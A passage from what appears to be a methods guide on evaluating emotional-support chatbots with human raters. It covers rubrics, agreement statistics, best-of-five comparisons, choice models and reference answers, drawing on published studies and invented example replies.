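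Gemini matched the experts better than the crowd did, with a median of 0.60. It didn't outperform the experts, though. Its scores were compared with the median of three people, which is steadier than any one person's judgement. The comparison with the crowd was also uneven, because the researchers' prompt gave the models several pages of guidance on empathic communication and three examples with expert scores, while the crowdworkers had nothing comparable from these experts.

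The models also had a serious weakness in judging whether replies dismissed emotions. Gemini reached only 0.17, and in a separate comparison of prompts none of the three models got above 0.14. A team that relied on such a judge could miss the replies most likely to hurt someone. Kumar and colleagues (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2026) recommend measuring how well experts agree on each question before trusting a model to answer it.

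### How many levels to use

Yes/no questions work well for judging whether a reply does something specific. Pang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *I Understand How You Feel*, labelled replies for emotional validation, which they define as explicitly acknowledging that the user's feelings make sense. Crowdworkers judging whether a reply did this had an agreement score of 0.752. The score was only 0.448 for three native speakers judging whether the *next* reply should do it. Both were yes/no questions, so using that format does not ensure agreement when the answer depends on opinion.

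Yes/no answers also lose detail. A reply that validates the user's feelings in passing and one that does it well both get a yes, and so does a chatbot that validates every message whether or not the user needs it. A follow-up question about degree can recover some of this detail.

Three levels let raters separate good replies from mediocre and bad ones without agonising over small differences. Luo and colleagues chose Good, Fair and Poor for supportiveness partly to avoid overburdening raters. Their student raters agreed closely, with an intraclass correlation (an agreement measure for graded scores, where 1 is perfect) of 0.87. But three levels do little to separate good replies from one another. When an LLM judge used the same scale, with Good as 1 and Poor as 3, all five speaking models averaged between 1.00 and 1.34 on each of the benchmark's three parts.

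Raters will match exactly less often on a scale with five or seven levels than on a shorter one. Kumar and colleagues also calculated F1 scores, which in this case give credit only for exact matches. The experts averaged 63.9 out of 100 on EPITOME's three-point questions and 32.0 on Perceived Empathy's seven-point ones. Their average weighted kappa, however, was higher on Perceived Empathy (0.60) than on EPITOME (0.46). On the seven-point scale, the experts evidently disagreed often but usually not by much. A longer scale is therefore not necessarily less reliable, as long as the analysis treats a one-point difference as a small disagreement.

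Turning seven-point scores into yes/no answers is risky because an analyst who has seen the results can raise or lower the reported agreement by choosing where to split the scale. When Kumar and colleagues compared one expert with the crowd on whether a reply would make someone feel accepted, the F1 score ranged from 45 to 94.7 depending on the split.

A five-point scale is a reasonable default for naturalness, style and overall support, and yes/no questions are a reasonable default for particular acts such as giving advice. A seven-point scale is worth using only if raters in a pilot use most of its range and can explain how a 5 differs from a 6.

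### A model rubric

Adding levels to a scale does little good if raters have to guess what each one means. An anchored level is a score with a description, so that a 3 means roughly the same thing to every rater. The descriptions should follow a single quality from low to high. On Luo and colleagues' six-level scale for how much a model's replies vary between contexts, replies at level 4 differ significantly and adapt to the context, while replies at level 5 differ clearly but have "template-like" wording. A set of replies could fit both descriptions, and a rater would have no good way to choose between them.

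It also helps to tell raters what not to reward. *VIBE-Bench* warns them not to give a high helpfulness score just because a reply is long, and not to credit a reply with referring to the user's situation when it is merely empathetic.

The rubric below is an invented example that follows this advice. It is for a chatbot whose style target is "everyday words, one to three short sentences, no lists". Raters give a score of 2 or 4 to replies that fall between two descriptions.

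| Aspect and question | 1 | 3 | 5 | Ignore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Naturalness:** Could a person have typed this at this point? | Reads like a document or a script | Reads like conversation, but with stock phrases or stiff wording | Nothing in the form or wording seems out of place | Whether it is kind or useful |
| **Style:** Does it match the target? | Misses the target on every point | Matches on some points | Matches on every point | Whether it is kind or sounds human |
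| **Emotional support:** How well does it respond to the user's distress? | Ignores, dismisses or worsens the feeling | Acknowledges the feeling in words that would suit almost any bad news | Acknowledges the feeling with details from the message, and offers a fitting question, choice or suggestion | Spelling, length and formality |

Here is how one rater might score replies A and E.

| Reply | Naturalness | Style | Emotional support |
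|---|---|---|---|
| A: "I'm so sorry you're going through this. Your feelings are valid, and I'm always here for you." | 3: three stock phrases | 4: short, but "your feelings are valid" is not everyday wording | 3: would suit almost any bad news |
| E: "Failing a driving test is common. You can book another once the waiting period ends." | 4: believable, if slightly like a leaflet | 4: short and plain, but "waiting period" sounds official | 1: ignores the user's feeling of being stupid |

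E is the more natural reply and A the more supportive one, which a single score for quality would have hidden.

Raters will probably disagree about the 1 for E. "Failing a driving test is common" could be a brush-off, or it could reassure someone who has just written that everyone else passed first time. In one of the Lend an Ear conversations, a supporter wrote something similar, "Yea, we all wish things were different". The experts considered it dismissive because it treated the person's trouble as something everyone has. Four crowdworkers each labelled it differently, as validating emotions, encouraging elaboration, demonstrating understanding and dismissing emotions. Rubric writers should look for sentences like this in a pilot, decide how to score them, and add them to the rubric as examples.

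The support scale still combines acknowledgement with help. A longer rubric could replace it with yes/no questions, such as whether the reply mentions the user's feeling, refers to something specific in their message, invites them to say more, or gives advice they didn't ask for.

### When separate scores are not separate

Kumar and colleagues detected the overlap between the three EmpatheticDialogues questions with the variance inflation factor, or VIF. To calculate it, statisticians predict the scores on one question from the scores on all the others and find *R*², the share of the variation that the prediction accounts for. Then

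VIF = 1 / (1 − *R*²).

If the other questions predict nothing, *R*² is 0 and the VIF is 1. An *R*² of 0.75 gives a VIF of 4, and 0.90 gives 10. Kumar and colleagues treat values up to 4 as low and values of 10 or more as high. Eight of the nine Perceived Empathy questions also had VIFs above 10 in the experts' scores, because raters had to say separately whether a reply would make someone feel understood, validated, affirmed, accepted and seen, and few replies would do one of these without the others. Asking only one or two of those questions would have given almost the same information for much less work.

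Overlap can also come from careless descriptions. In *ComPASS*, a reply with a strong "AI feel" gets 2 for empathy, although that is a fault of naturalness. A reply needs a gentle tone to get 4 for fluency, although a cold sentence can be fluent. The level 3 descriptions for informativeness and safety also mention lack of warmth, so a cold reply can lose marks on four of the six scales. Across the twelve model set-ups that Huang and colleagues tested with full user profiles, average empathy and average fluency have a correlation of 0.99. Some of this must be because stronger models are better at everything, but with these descriptions nobody can tell how much. *VIBE-Bench* has a milder form of the problem. Its top level for naturalness includes warm language, so Reply E could never reach it.

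Even with clean descriptions, raters are prone to the halo effect, in which an overall impression pulls separate scores in the same direction. A rater touched by reply A may give it an extra point for naturalness without noticing, and one annoyed by D's bullet points may overlook its sound advice.

Using different raters for each aspect largely prevents this but takes more people. With fewer raters, each person can score all the replies for naturalness, then all for style, then all for support. By the time they start on style, they are less likely to remember each reply's naturalness score.

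To check whether the problem remains, researchers can add two spelling mistakes to reply C and give the original and altered versions to different raters. The naturalness score may change, but the support score should stay about the same, because the offer to vent or plan hasn't changed. If the support score falls by a whole point across several such pairs, the raters are marking support down for bad spelling. This is better evidence than a high correlation between the two scores, which could just mean that the more natural replies were also more supportive.

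### Adding the scores together

People who commission a test often want one number. In an invented example, two systems have these averages:

| | Naturalness | Style | Emotional support |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 4.6 | 4.2 | 3.4 |
| System B | 3.8 | 3.9 | 4.5 |

With equal weights, systems A and B both average 4.07. If support counts double, A gets (4.6 + 4.2 + 2 × 3.4) / 4 = 3.90 and B gets 4.18. If naturalness counts double, A leads by 4.20 to 4.00. The raters' judgements are the same in all three cases, and the winner depends on what the chatbot is for. A bereavement service should presumably prefer B, and a company making game characters might prefer A. Whoever runs the test should choose the weights before seeing the scores, since it is easy afterwards to justify weights that favour one's own system.

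Equal weights are also a choice, and they may not give each quality equal influence. If a rubric has five questions about warmth and one about advice, a plain average gives warmth five-sixths of the weight. The spread of the scores matters too. If every system averages between 4.7 and 4.9 for naturalness but between 2.5 and 4.5 for support, support will decide most of the ranking even if the two have equal weights.

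A total can also hide a reply that no chatbot should send. Reply B tells the user that failing does mean they're stupid. On the model rubric it might get 4 for naturalness, 5 for style and 1 for support, for a total of 10, the same as Reply A. A minimum score prevents this, for example by failing any reply that gets 1 for support, whatever its total. The number of failures should then appear next to the averages, because one insult in a hundred replies lowers a system's average support score by at most 0.04.

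## Running a pick-the-best comparison

In a pick-the-best comparison, nobody has to decide in advance how much naturalness, style and emotional support should each count, because raters weigh them when they choose. If system A's reply is natural but cool and system B's is stiffer but kinder, some raters will pick A and others B, and the result is the number who picked each. But a pick depends on everything else on the screen, so presentation matters more than when raters score one reply at a time.

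### What the rater sees

All five systems in a best-of-five test need the same context and the same instructions. If one model were told to answer in two sentences and another were given no length limit, raters would partly be comparing the instructions. *HEART* told every model to respond as a supportive listener in one to three sentences, and asked the human writers for replies of the same length.

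Raters shouldn't know who wrote each reply, or their ratings will mix their opinions of the words with their opinions of AI. In *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?*, online participants rated answers to patients' questions from physicians and from ChatGPT. They rated the chatbot's answers as more empathic, but they also gave higher empathy ratings to answers they believed a physician had written. Chatbot answers that the researchers had attributed to a physician got the highest ratings. In an experiment from *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, 195 participants each chose 16 times between a human's response and an AI's, and they chose the human's 62.1% of the time. Plain labels from "Reply 1" to "Reply 5" avoid most of this bias. A reply that begins "As an AI" still reveals its source, but it should be left unedited because users would see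 that wording too.

A program should shuffle the five replies separately for each rater and context, and record each reply's position on the screen. Over 200 picks, raters should choose each position about 40 times. If they choose the top position 60 times, they are probably favouring whatever they read first.

Formatting should be the same for every reply, except where it is part of the reply. *CounselPlex* (2026) compared two spoken counselling systems and gave both the same synthetic voice, so that the voice couldn't affect the votes. The equivalent for text is to use the same font, box size and markup rendering, so that one system's bold type doesn't appear as asterisks. The bullet points in reply D should stay, because rewriting them as a paragraph would hide a fault that raters ought to notice.

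Length is also part of the reply, though it can mislead raters. In *CEM* (2021), a comparison of older empathetic chatbots, crowdworkers judged which of two replies conveyed more information about the context. Another chatbot's replies averaged 12.8 words and CEM's averaged 9.6, and the researchers suspected that some raters had counted the extra words as information. Cutting replies to equal length would damage them, so it is better to report how often the longest of the five won, which would be about 20% if length had no effect.

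Raters also need time to read. *ProactBench* (2026), a benchmark for chatbots that offer help beyond the request, had eight online workers compare pairs of paragraph-length replies. The researchers had decided in advance to exclude anyone whose median time was under 60 seconds per pair. One worker took 20 seconds and disagreed with most of the others. Excluding that worker raised the share of picks for the favoured set of replies from 79.9% to 89.5%. Since one exclusion can move a result by almost ten points, the cut-off has to be set before anyone sees the picks. It should also fit the material. The driving-test message and its five replies total 97 words, which take about 25 seconds to read at an ordinary pace, so a 60-second minimum would exclude careful raters.

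### The question and the ways out of it

A question about a specific purpose is clearer than "Which reply is best?", which leaves each rater to decide what "best" means. Liang, Zou and Yu (2020), in *Beyond User Self-Reported Likert Scale Ratings*, asked experts to imagine themselves as the user and say which conversation would make them more likely to come back. For the driving-test replies, raters would probably favour A or C if asked "Which would you most like to receive?", but might also pick E if asked "Which sounds most like something a person would type here?"

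Raters also need a rule for close calls, and studies have used different ones. *FACES* (2026), a system for support conversations that include images, had annotators name a winner only when one reply was clearly better overall, and call a tie when the replies had different strengths and weaknesses. *CEM* allowed ties but encouraged raters to choose. Under the *FACES* rule, reply A against reply E could well be a tie, because A is kind but stiff and E is natural but cold. Under the *CEM* rule, most raters would pick one of them, and some of those picks would be close to random.

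The reported win rate can depend on how the analyst counts ties. In *CounselPlex*, five people each compared the same 20 pairs of responses. They preferred the new system 52 times and its rival 33 times, and answered "about the same" 15 times. The new system's win rate is 61% if ties are excluded, 52% if they are included but not counted as wins, and 59.5% if each counts as half a win. All three figures are correct, and readers need the raw counts to see how they relate.

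"None is good" causes a similar problem. Suppose a system gets 60 picks in 200 contexts and raters reject all five replies in another 20. Its share is 30% of all contexts but 33% of those with a winner. A sixth button also loses information, because a rater who presses it doesn't say which bad reply was the least bad. Asking about quality after the pick avoids both difficulties. An invented set of instructions might read:

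> Read the conversation and then all five replies. Which reply would you most like to receive if you had written the last message? If you can't choose between two, tick both. Is the best reply good enough to send? Answer yes or no.

Two ticks count as half a pick each. The yes/no answer shows how often even the winner was poor.

### What one pick leaves open

Five replies make ten pairs. A rater's choice of the best reply shows that they prefer it to each of the other four, but not how those four compare with each other. Asking for the worst reply as well gives the rater's preference in three more pairs, and a full ranking gives it in all ten.

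| Rater's task | Example answer | Pairs settled | Pairs left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the best | C | 4 | All six among A, B, D and E |
| Pick the best and the worst | C best, B worst | 7 | A and D, A and E, D and E |
| Rank all five | C, A, E, D, B | 10 | None |

Pairs derived from the same pick are not independent evidence. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), which examines whether people prefer replies that agree with them, expanded 3,144 picks among four replies into 9,432 pairs, three for each pick. This format is convenient for analysis, but margins of error that treat all 9,432 pairs as independent will be too narrow, because the raters made only 3,144 decisions.

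Asking raters to pick both the best and the worst reply is usually called best-worst scaling. A reply gets +1 each time a rater calls it the best, −1 each time a rater calls it the worst, and 0 otherwise. In the earlier invented example with ten raters, C got six picks, A three and E one. If eight of those raters also call B the worst and two call D the worst, the average scores are C 0.6, A 0.3, E 0.1, D −0.2 and B −0.8. The scores now separate the insult from the tone-deaf list, neither of which had any picks before, and the extra question took each rater only a few seconds.

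Published tests that ask for a single pick from five replies seem to be rare. The closest example in counselling is *PsyChat* (2023), in which three professional counsellors each picked the best of three shuffled replies for each of 100 dialogue histories. One reply came from the original human counsellor, one from PsyChat, and one from a baseline model without PsyChat's extra training. On average, each counsellor picked the human reply 50 times, PsyChat's 42 times and the baseline's 8 times.

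The researchers concluded that PsyChat's replies were comparable in quality to the human ones. The picks don't fully establish this, because we don't know which reply the counsellors would have chosen in the eight cases where they picked the baseline. If all eight had gone to PsyChat, the result would have been 50 to 50, and if all had gone to the human, it would have been 58 to 42 in the human's favour. PsyChat also benefited from best-of-*n* selection, since a program chose each machine reply from ten candidates, while the human counsellor wrote only one.

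A full ranking shows which reply each rater thinks is best. In *Empathy-R1*, Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked 20 members of the public to rank replies from six systems to a sample of 100 long Chinese posts about personal problems. The raters judged overall quality, guided by fluency, understanding, comfort and advice. If the rankings were random, each system would come first 16.7% of the time. The Empathy-R1 system came first 44.3% of the time on posts from the collection its training data came from, and 37.5% of the time on posts from an older collection.

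The rankings also show how Empathy-R1 placed when it didn't win, which a count of first places would miss. On the first collection, it came second only 12% of the time. Its average rank was 2.60, so in the remaining 44% of cases its replies averaged about 4.4, roughly the middle of the four places left. Raters tended either to like its replies best or to put them well down the list. Someone choosing a chatbot for distressed users might prefer a system that wins less often but seldom comes fifth.

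Raters can also rank replies on each aspect separately. The three annotators in *Modeling Multiple Support Strategies within a Single Turn for Emotional Support Conversations* ranked three systems from 1 to 3 on 50 dialogues. The two systems that could use several support strategies in one message had similar average ranks for identifying the problem (1.90 and 1.92) but clearly different ones for suggestions (1.62 and 1.98). Ranking three systems takes little more work than picking a winner, but ranking five replies means deciding whether a cold reply is better than a bulleted list, which many raters will do carelessly. For five replies, having raters pick only the best and the worst is a sensible default.

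### How many picks make a result

In a best-of-five test without ties, guessing gives each system 20% of the picks. Suppose a system gets 30% in 200 contexts, with a different rater for each context so that the picks are independent. The usual 95% interval for a share *p* from *n* picks is

*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*),

which here is 30% ± 6.4 points, or about 24% to 36%. The interval lies above 20%, so the system did better than chance.

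It may still not be better than the runner-up. The shares in one test are linked, since every pick for one system is a pick lost to the others, and the margin on the gap between two shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ is

1.96 × √((*p*₁ + *p*₂ − (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²)/*n*).

If the winner has 30% of the picks and the runner-up has 24%, the gap is 6 points with a margin of error of about 10, so the order of the top two could easily be due to chance. Reducing the margin to 6 points would take about 570 picks. A report that gives only "30%, significantly above chance" compares the winner with random picking, but readers probably want to know whether it beat the other systems.

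Both formulas assume that the picks are independent, and in most tests they aren't. If five raters judge each of 40 contexts, there are 200 picks, but the five people reading the same replies will often choose the same one. In the extreme case where they always agree, the test contains only 40 separate results. The interval is then about 16% to 44%, and the win over chance disappears. (Two raters who choose at random among five replies will still agree a fifth of the time, so raw agreement needs a correction for chance.)

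Picks from the same rater are also linked. In *CounselPlex*, all five participants preferred the new system, by margins ranging from 11–9 to 13–5. The researchers tested the result by person rather than by pick and got a *p*-value of 0.0625, just above the conventional 0.05 threshold. Five raters can never reach significance with this test, however strong their preferences, because the chance that all five lean the same way when raters have no preference is 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 0.0625. Six unanimous raters would give 0.031.

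Resampling is a practical way to allow for repeated contexts, and *ProactBench* used it. A program draws contexts at random from the test, allowing repeats, keeps every pick that belongs to each one, and recalculates the shares. It repeats this thousands of times and reports the range that covers the middle 95% of the results. If only a few raters made all the picks, the program should resample the raters too. Otherwise the interval accounts for variation between contexts but not between raters.

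### From shares to strengths

A 30% share in a best-of-five test and a 63% win rate in a pairwise test look very different, but they can describe the same system. The Luce choice model, named after the psychologist R. Duncan Luce, connects them. It gives each option *i* a strength *w*ᵢ, and the probability that a rater picks it is its share of the total strength on offer:

P(*i*) = *w*ᵢ / Σ *w*ⱼ,

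where the sum runs over all the options on the screen. With two options this becomes *w*ᵢ / (*w*ᵢ + *w*ⱼ), which is the Bradley–Terry model, the standard way to turn pairwise results into a ranking.

Suppose raters prefer system A two to one over each of four equal rivals. A has a strength of 2 and each rival has a strength of 1, so A wins 2/3 of its pairwise comparisons but only 2/6, or 33%, of the picks when all five appear together. The opening figures can be explained by reversing this calculation. If one system gets 30% of the picks and four equal rivals get 17.5% each, its expected pairwise win rate is 30/(30 + 17.5), or 63%.

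The model relies on the ratio between how often raters pick any two replies staying the same, whatever other replies are shown. If raters pick A twice as often as D, they should still do so after the test organiser adds or removes a third reply. This assumption is reasonable when the replies are all quite different, but it fails badly when two of them are nearly the same.

### When two replies are nearly the same

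In the example where A gets 33%, one of the four rivals might be replaced with a near-copy of A, perhaps from a slightly newer version of the same model. Under the Luce model, both copies have a strength of 2, so the total is 7 and each should get 29% of the picks. But raters may see the two copies as one option. They would then choose among four kinds of reply with strengths of 2, 1, 1 and 1, and the two copies would split 40% of the picks between them.

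| | A and four distinct rivals | With a near-copy, by the Luce model | With a near-copy, if raters treat the two as one |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 33% | 29% | 20% |
| Near-copy of A | – | 29% | 20% |
| Each other rival | 17% | 14% | 20% |

In the last column, each of the five systems gets 20% of the picks, although raters still prefer A two to one over any of the weaker systems. The same thing happens in elections when two similar candidates split the vote. With more raters, the 20% would be more precise but still misleading.

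Chatbots are prone to vote splitting because their replies resemble one another. In a hypothetical test, four chatbots all follow the supportive template that Gueorguieva and colleagues identified, and a person writes the fifth reply. If 60% of raters prefer the template and split their votes evenly among the chatbots, each chatbot gets 15%. The human reply wins with 40%, even though most raters preferred the template.

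In *Empathy-R1*, two similar systems may have split first places between them. Two of the six systems were the same model, Qwen3-8B, with and without a step in which it reasons before replying. On the first collection of posts, they took 16.3% and 11.4% of first places. Yao and colleagues describe their own system's 44.3% as nearly four times the rate of the closest competitor, but it is 2.7 times 16.3%. If raters saw the two Qwen replies as much the same, it is fairer to compare 44.3% with their combined 27.7%, which lowers the ratio to 1.6. With full rankings, an analyst can check this by deleting one Qwen entry from every ranking and counting how many of its first places pass to the other.

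Some researchers remove near-copies before raters see them. The program that assembled the option sets for *CommunityBench* compared numerical representations of Reddit comments and rejected any comment whose similarity to one already in the set was 0.8 or more. A person should check what such a filter removes, because Reply B would probably score as a near-copy of the reference answer despite meaning the opposite.

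Zhang and colleagues went further and deliberately sampled replies that differed from one another. This suited their aim of learning what people want, but it would spoil a comparison of chatbots, because raters would be judging replies that the chatbots don't normally give. For a comparison, it is better to keep related systems off the same screen. If two of six systems are versions of one model, every set of five can include either version but not both, and a separate pairwise test can compare the two directly. A pairwise test is also a useful check on any surprising best-of-five result, because it has no third reply that could split the vote with a similar one.

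### Comparing people and models in HEART

*HEART* used pairwise comparisons throughout. In 20 of its 300 dialogue histories, a language model had rewritten the user's messages to make them hostile. For each history, 16 models and three people from a pool of 12 each wrote a reply. Human raters saw two replies in random order without knowing the sources, picked one and explained why. They had no rubric, because the researchers wanted their natural reactions. Each pair got five human judgements.

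When a model's reply met a human one, the raters preferred the model's in 46.8% of comparisons and the human's in 35.8%, with ties in the rest. That is 57% for the models if ties are left out. The researchers used a Bradley–Terry model to turn the head-to-head results into Elo ratings, a scale borrowed from chess on which a gap of 400 points means odds of ten to one. GPT-5 came first with 1611.8 and Polaris 4.0 second with 1604.0. The gap of 7.8 points corresponds to an expected win rate of 51%, so the order of the two means very little. (Hippocratic AI, which makes Polaris, took part in the study.)

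The original human replies from ESConv came last, with a rating of 1343.1, below even an old Llama model. GPT-5 would be expected to beat them 82% of the time. But the best of the newly written human replies were rated 1510.0, which implies that they would beat the originals 72% of the time. The original supporters were typing one message among many in a live chat, whereas the new writers were composing a single reply for a test. Whether a model "beats humans" can therefore depend on which humans wrote the replies and under what conditions.

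Across 1,125 pairs, people agreed with each other 79.5% of the time and with LLM judges 78.7% of the time. On pairs where the five human raters had no clear consensus, agreement between people and LLM judges fell to 61.3%. A judge that had to name a winner would match about half of the human majorities by guessing, so 61.3% is only about 11 percentage points better than chance. Some of the fall is unavoidable, since a three-to-two majority could easily have gone the other way with different raters. But the judges' errors also favoured warm replies that had little to do with the particular conversation, so a judge would probably choose that kind of reply in a close call.

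*HEART* also reports a Fleiss kappa of 0.673, a version of kappa for more than two raters. The sentence that contains it is about how consistent the *human replies* were, which would make it a fact about the writers. The methods section, however, uses Fleiss kappa for agreement between raters, and the arithmetic supports that reading. Suppose raters answer "A", "B" or "tie", with ties 17.4% of the time and the rest divided equally because the order is random. Two raters would then agree by chance in 0.413² + 0.413² + 0.174² = 37.1% of cases. Kappa is the agreement above chance divided by the most that was possible:

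(0.795 − 0.371) / (1 − 0.371) = 0.67.

With no tie option, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa only 0.59. So 0.673 almost certainly measures how well raters agreed on which reply was better, not how consistently people write replies. The calculation also suggests that human raters could call ties, although one passage says they couldn't. The paper gives the number of raters as 15 in two places and eight in another. None of this overturns the main results, but anyone copying the protocol would have to decide these details for themselves.

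### Whether to compare or to score

Like Madani and Srihari, Liang and colleagues consider comparing easier than scoring. They studied 3,608 spoken conversations about films between Amazon customers and a chatbot. At the end, each customer rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to talk to it again, and 44% chose 5, a clear ceiling effect.

Two researchers with experience of training chatbots then compared 400 pairs of these conversations and agreed closely (kappa 0.83). Their verdicts contradicted the customers' scores in about a third of the pairs. When the scores differed by one point, the researchers chose the lower-scoring conversation 45% of the time, so a one-point gap barely predicted their choice. When the scores differed by four points, they chose the lower-scoring one 16% of the time. This is weaker support for comparison than it seems, because the raters changed along with the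 method. The customers had taken part in the conversations and had no training, while the researchers read transcripts and knew the system's business well. The researchers might also have agreed closely if they had given scores.

Santhanam and Shaikh (2019), in *Towards Best Experiment Design for Evaluating Dialogue System Output*, made a cleaner comparison by giving separate groups of 40 crowdworkers the same 50 Reddit conversations. One group scored replies from 1 to 6. Another ranked them from best to worst. A third saw a human reply with a fixed value of 100 and scored each machine reply relative to it, from 0 to 999. The table shows intraclass correlations. "Consistency" measures whether raters put the replies in a similar order, and "agreement" is also lower when some raters are more generous than others.

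| Method | Consistency: readability | Consistency: coherence | Agreement: readability | Agreement: coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores from 1 to 6 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.59 | 0.77 |
| Ranking | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Numbers relative to a human reply | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.92 |

Ranking was no more consistent than scoring. It did better only on agreement, where it had an automatic advantage because every rater has exactly one first place and one last place to give, so nobody can be generous. The numerical scale with a fixed point gave the best results, which suggests that raters need something to compare with and that a scoring test can supply it. But on this scale, ratings for readability and coherence had a correlation of 0.79, compared with 0.1 for ordinary scores, so raters may have been reliably recording one general impression.

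In *Which Method(s) to Pick when Evaluating Large Language Models with Humans?*, Popp, Keck and colleagues (2025) had 20 people judge texts by four models, with five people for each of four methods. GPT-4 came first and Mistral last under every method. Pairwise comparison put Luminous-Base, by far the weakest of the four on a public leaderboard, second and Llama 2 third, while the other methods reversed them. With five raters per method, this difference could be chance, and the researchers say the study is too small for meaningful comparisons between the models.

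They also estimated what a properly sized comparison of the four models would cost at €12 an hour.

| Method | Minutes per rater | Estimated raters needed | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores from 1 to 5 | 26 | 32 | €169 |
| Best-worst scaling | 38 | 285 | €2,179 |
| Yes/no questions | 33 | 382 | €2,492 |
| Pairwise comparison | 61 | 299 | €3,673 |

On these figures, pairwise comparison takes nearly 22 times as much total rater time as scoring. Most of the difference comes from the number of raters needed, which the researchers estimated from the results of five people per method. The time per rater is more reliable, and it was only 2.3 times as long for pairwise comparison. Pairwise comparison was slow because eight texts make 28 pairs. Three of the five people who did it found it tedious or exhausting.

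The setting also limits how far these results apply to emotional support. Popp and colleagues asked about honesty and comprehensibility, and all the texts answered one question about why a company runs listening tests. Raters could check each answer against the source text, which gave them a fixed standard. Emotional support has no such standard, so scores may vary more between raters, and comparison may be more useful. A best-of-five test is also much quicker than theirs, because a rater reads five short replies once and picks one instead of comparing all ten pairs.

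Raters can compare replies with one another and still give each its own score. *Mixed Chain-of-Psychotherapies for Emotional Support Chatbot* (2024) had 16 volunteers read counselling dialogues and, for each client message, see seven replies in random order. They scored every reply from 1 to 5 on how comfortable it made them feel and how inclined they were to continue. Seven replies on a five-point scale must include ties, sometimes for the top score, so evaluators using this method should also ask raters which of the top-scoring replies is best.

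Aspect scores remain the better guide to what needs fixing, but picks become more useful once all the candidates score above 4.5 and the team has to choose one. A system's share of picks depends on its rivals, so shares from different rounds aren't directly comparable. A system with 30% of the picks this month may get 15% next month because two rivals improved, even if its own replies stay the same. Keeping one old system in every round gives the Bradley–Terry or Luce model a fixed reference for comparing the others.

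## Using reference answers

The reference answer to the driving-test message is "That sounds really hard, and it doesn't mean you're stupid." A test organiser could hide it among the candidate replies to see how the chatbots compare with a person, show it to raters as an example of a good reply, or have a program measure how closely each candidate resembles it. They could also use it, or a deliberately spoiled version, to identify raters who aren't paying attention.

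Some of these uses can't be combined. *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation* (2020) describes a German-to-English translation contest in which raters judged each translation against a visible human one. Because the visible translation was the standard, it couldn't also compete, so the organisers entered a second human translation. Raters may have marked the second one down just for differing from the first.

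### Who writes the reference

Crowdworkers wrote the replies in ESConv and EmpatheticDialogues. *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* used references by writers, and *PsyChat* used the counsellor's reply from the original conversation. For AttuneBench, Lubrano and colleagues had the participants themselves write ideal replies. A help-seeker knows best what they wanted to hear, though not necessarily what would help. A counsellor knows better what would help, but not necessarily what the help-seeker wanted to hear, and may write in a professional style that sounds odd from a friend-like chatbot.

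References can also come from existing text, in which case the selection rule affects what they are like. For their second study, Gueorguieva and colleagues used the top-voted Reddit comment on each post if it had at least 100 words. This rule excluded short comments and relied on the votes of forum readers rather than the judgment of the people who asked for support.

A reference reply may contain errors or be worse than a machine's reply, even though researchers often call it the "gold" reply. The clearest figures come from translation, because the yearly Conference on Machine Translation has raters mark errors in human references as well as in machine output. Kim, Park and Kim (2026) found in *REBEAL* that the human reference came first for five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, but for none of three in 2024. Between 19% and 87% of the reference segments contained at least one error,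 depending on the language pair and year.

Emotional-support references have similar problems, and ESConv's original replies came last in *HEART*. The references can also be incomplete. *Emotional Supporters often Use Multiple Strategies in a Single Turn* (Bai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that 2,525 of ESConv's 13,767 supporter turns (18%) used more than one support strategy, for example a comforting remark followed by a suggestion. Earlier studies had split such turns and treated each piece as a separate reply, so a reference taken from these pieces may contain only the comfort or only the suggestion. Anyone who takes references from ESConv should first join everything the supporter wrote before the user's next message.

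### Hiding the reference among the candidates

Bai and colleagues used the complete turns in a test with a hidden human reply. They drew 25 contexts from ESConv and collected six replies to each. One came from the original supporter, one each from GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, and three from versions of the older chatbot BlenderBot that the researchers had trained on ESConv. These versions, called MTL, MCC and CP, differ in how they plan support strategies. Six native speakers with a background in psychology rated the 150 shuffled replies from 1 to 7 on five aspects.

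The last two columns of the table show how much each system's replies overlapped with the human references across the whole test set. BLEU-2 counts shared words and word pairs, and ROUGE-L is based on the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts, even if other words come between them.

| Source | Fluency | Identifying the problem | Comforting | Suggestions | Overall | BLEU-2 | ROUGE-L |
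|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 6.08 | 6.06 | 5.70 | 5.30 | 5.60 | 3.88 | 13.36 |
| GPT-4o | 5.78 | 5.54 | 5.44 | 4.78 | 5.28 | 5.80 | 15.16 |
| MTL | 5.70 | 5.02 | 4.66 | 3.74 | 4.44 | 10.39 | 18.09 |
| Human supporter | 5.24 | 4.76 | 4.38 | 4.00 | 4.42 | – | – |
| MCC | 4.92 | 4.48 | 4.36 | 3.68 | 4.12 | 9.67 | 18.51 |
| CP | 4.74 | 4.10 | 3.72 | 3.18 | 3.80 | 5.25 | 15.34 |

The raters ranked DeepSeek-R1 first on every aspect, but it came last on both overlap scores. Overlap measures how closely a reply matches what the ESConv supporter wrote, which the raters didn't think was the best reply. The three models trained on ESConv ranked in the same order on BLEU-2 as on the raters' overall scores. Overlap may therefore help compare systems that all imitate the same references, but it is misleading when a system writes something different and better.

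Bai and colleagues write that both large language models significantly outperformed the human supporters on all five aspects. Their significance tests support this for DeepSeek-R1, but GPT-4o's leads on fluency and suggestions could be due to chance. There were six raters, but each reply probably got only two ratings, because every average is a multiple of 0.02, which is what 50 ratings per source would produce.

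The researchers' main caveat is that raters judged replies in isolation. The raters said afterwards that they tended to score replies higher if they looked long and comprehensive, and DeepSeek-R1's replies were nearly twice as long as MTL's. A thorough reply may look impressive on its own but be tiring as the eighth in a row, so Bai and colleagues want future tests to use whole conversations or live chats. They add that their raters had a background in psychology but were not trained counsellors.

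A hidden reference lets readers compare the models' scores with a human score. Without it, they couldn't tell whether 5.60 out of 7 is better or worse than what a person would get. But these human replies came from crowdworkers typing in a live chat, so the result is weak evidence of how the models compare with counsellors.

### Showing the reference to raters

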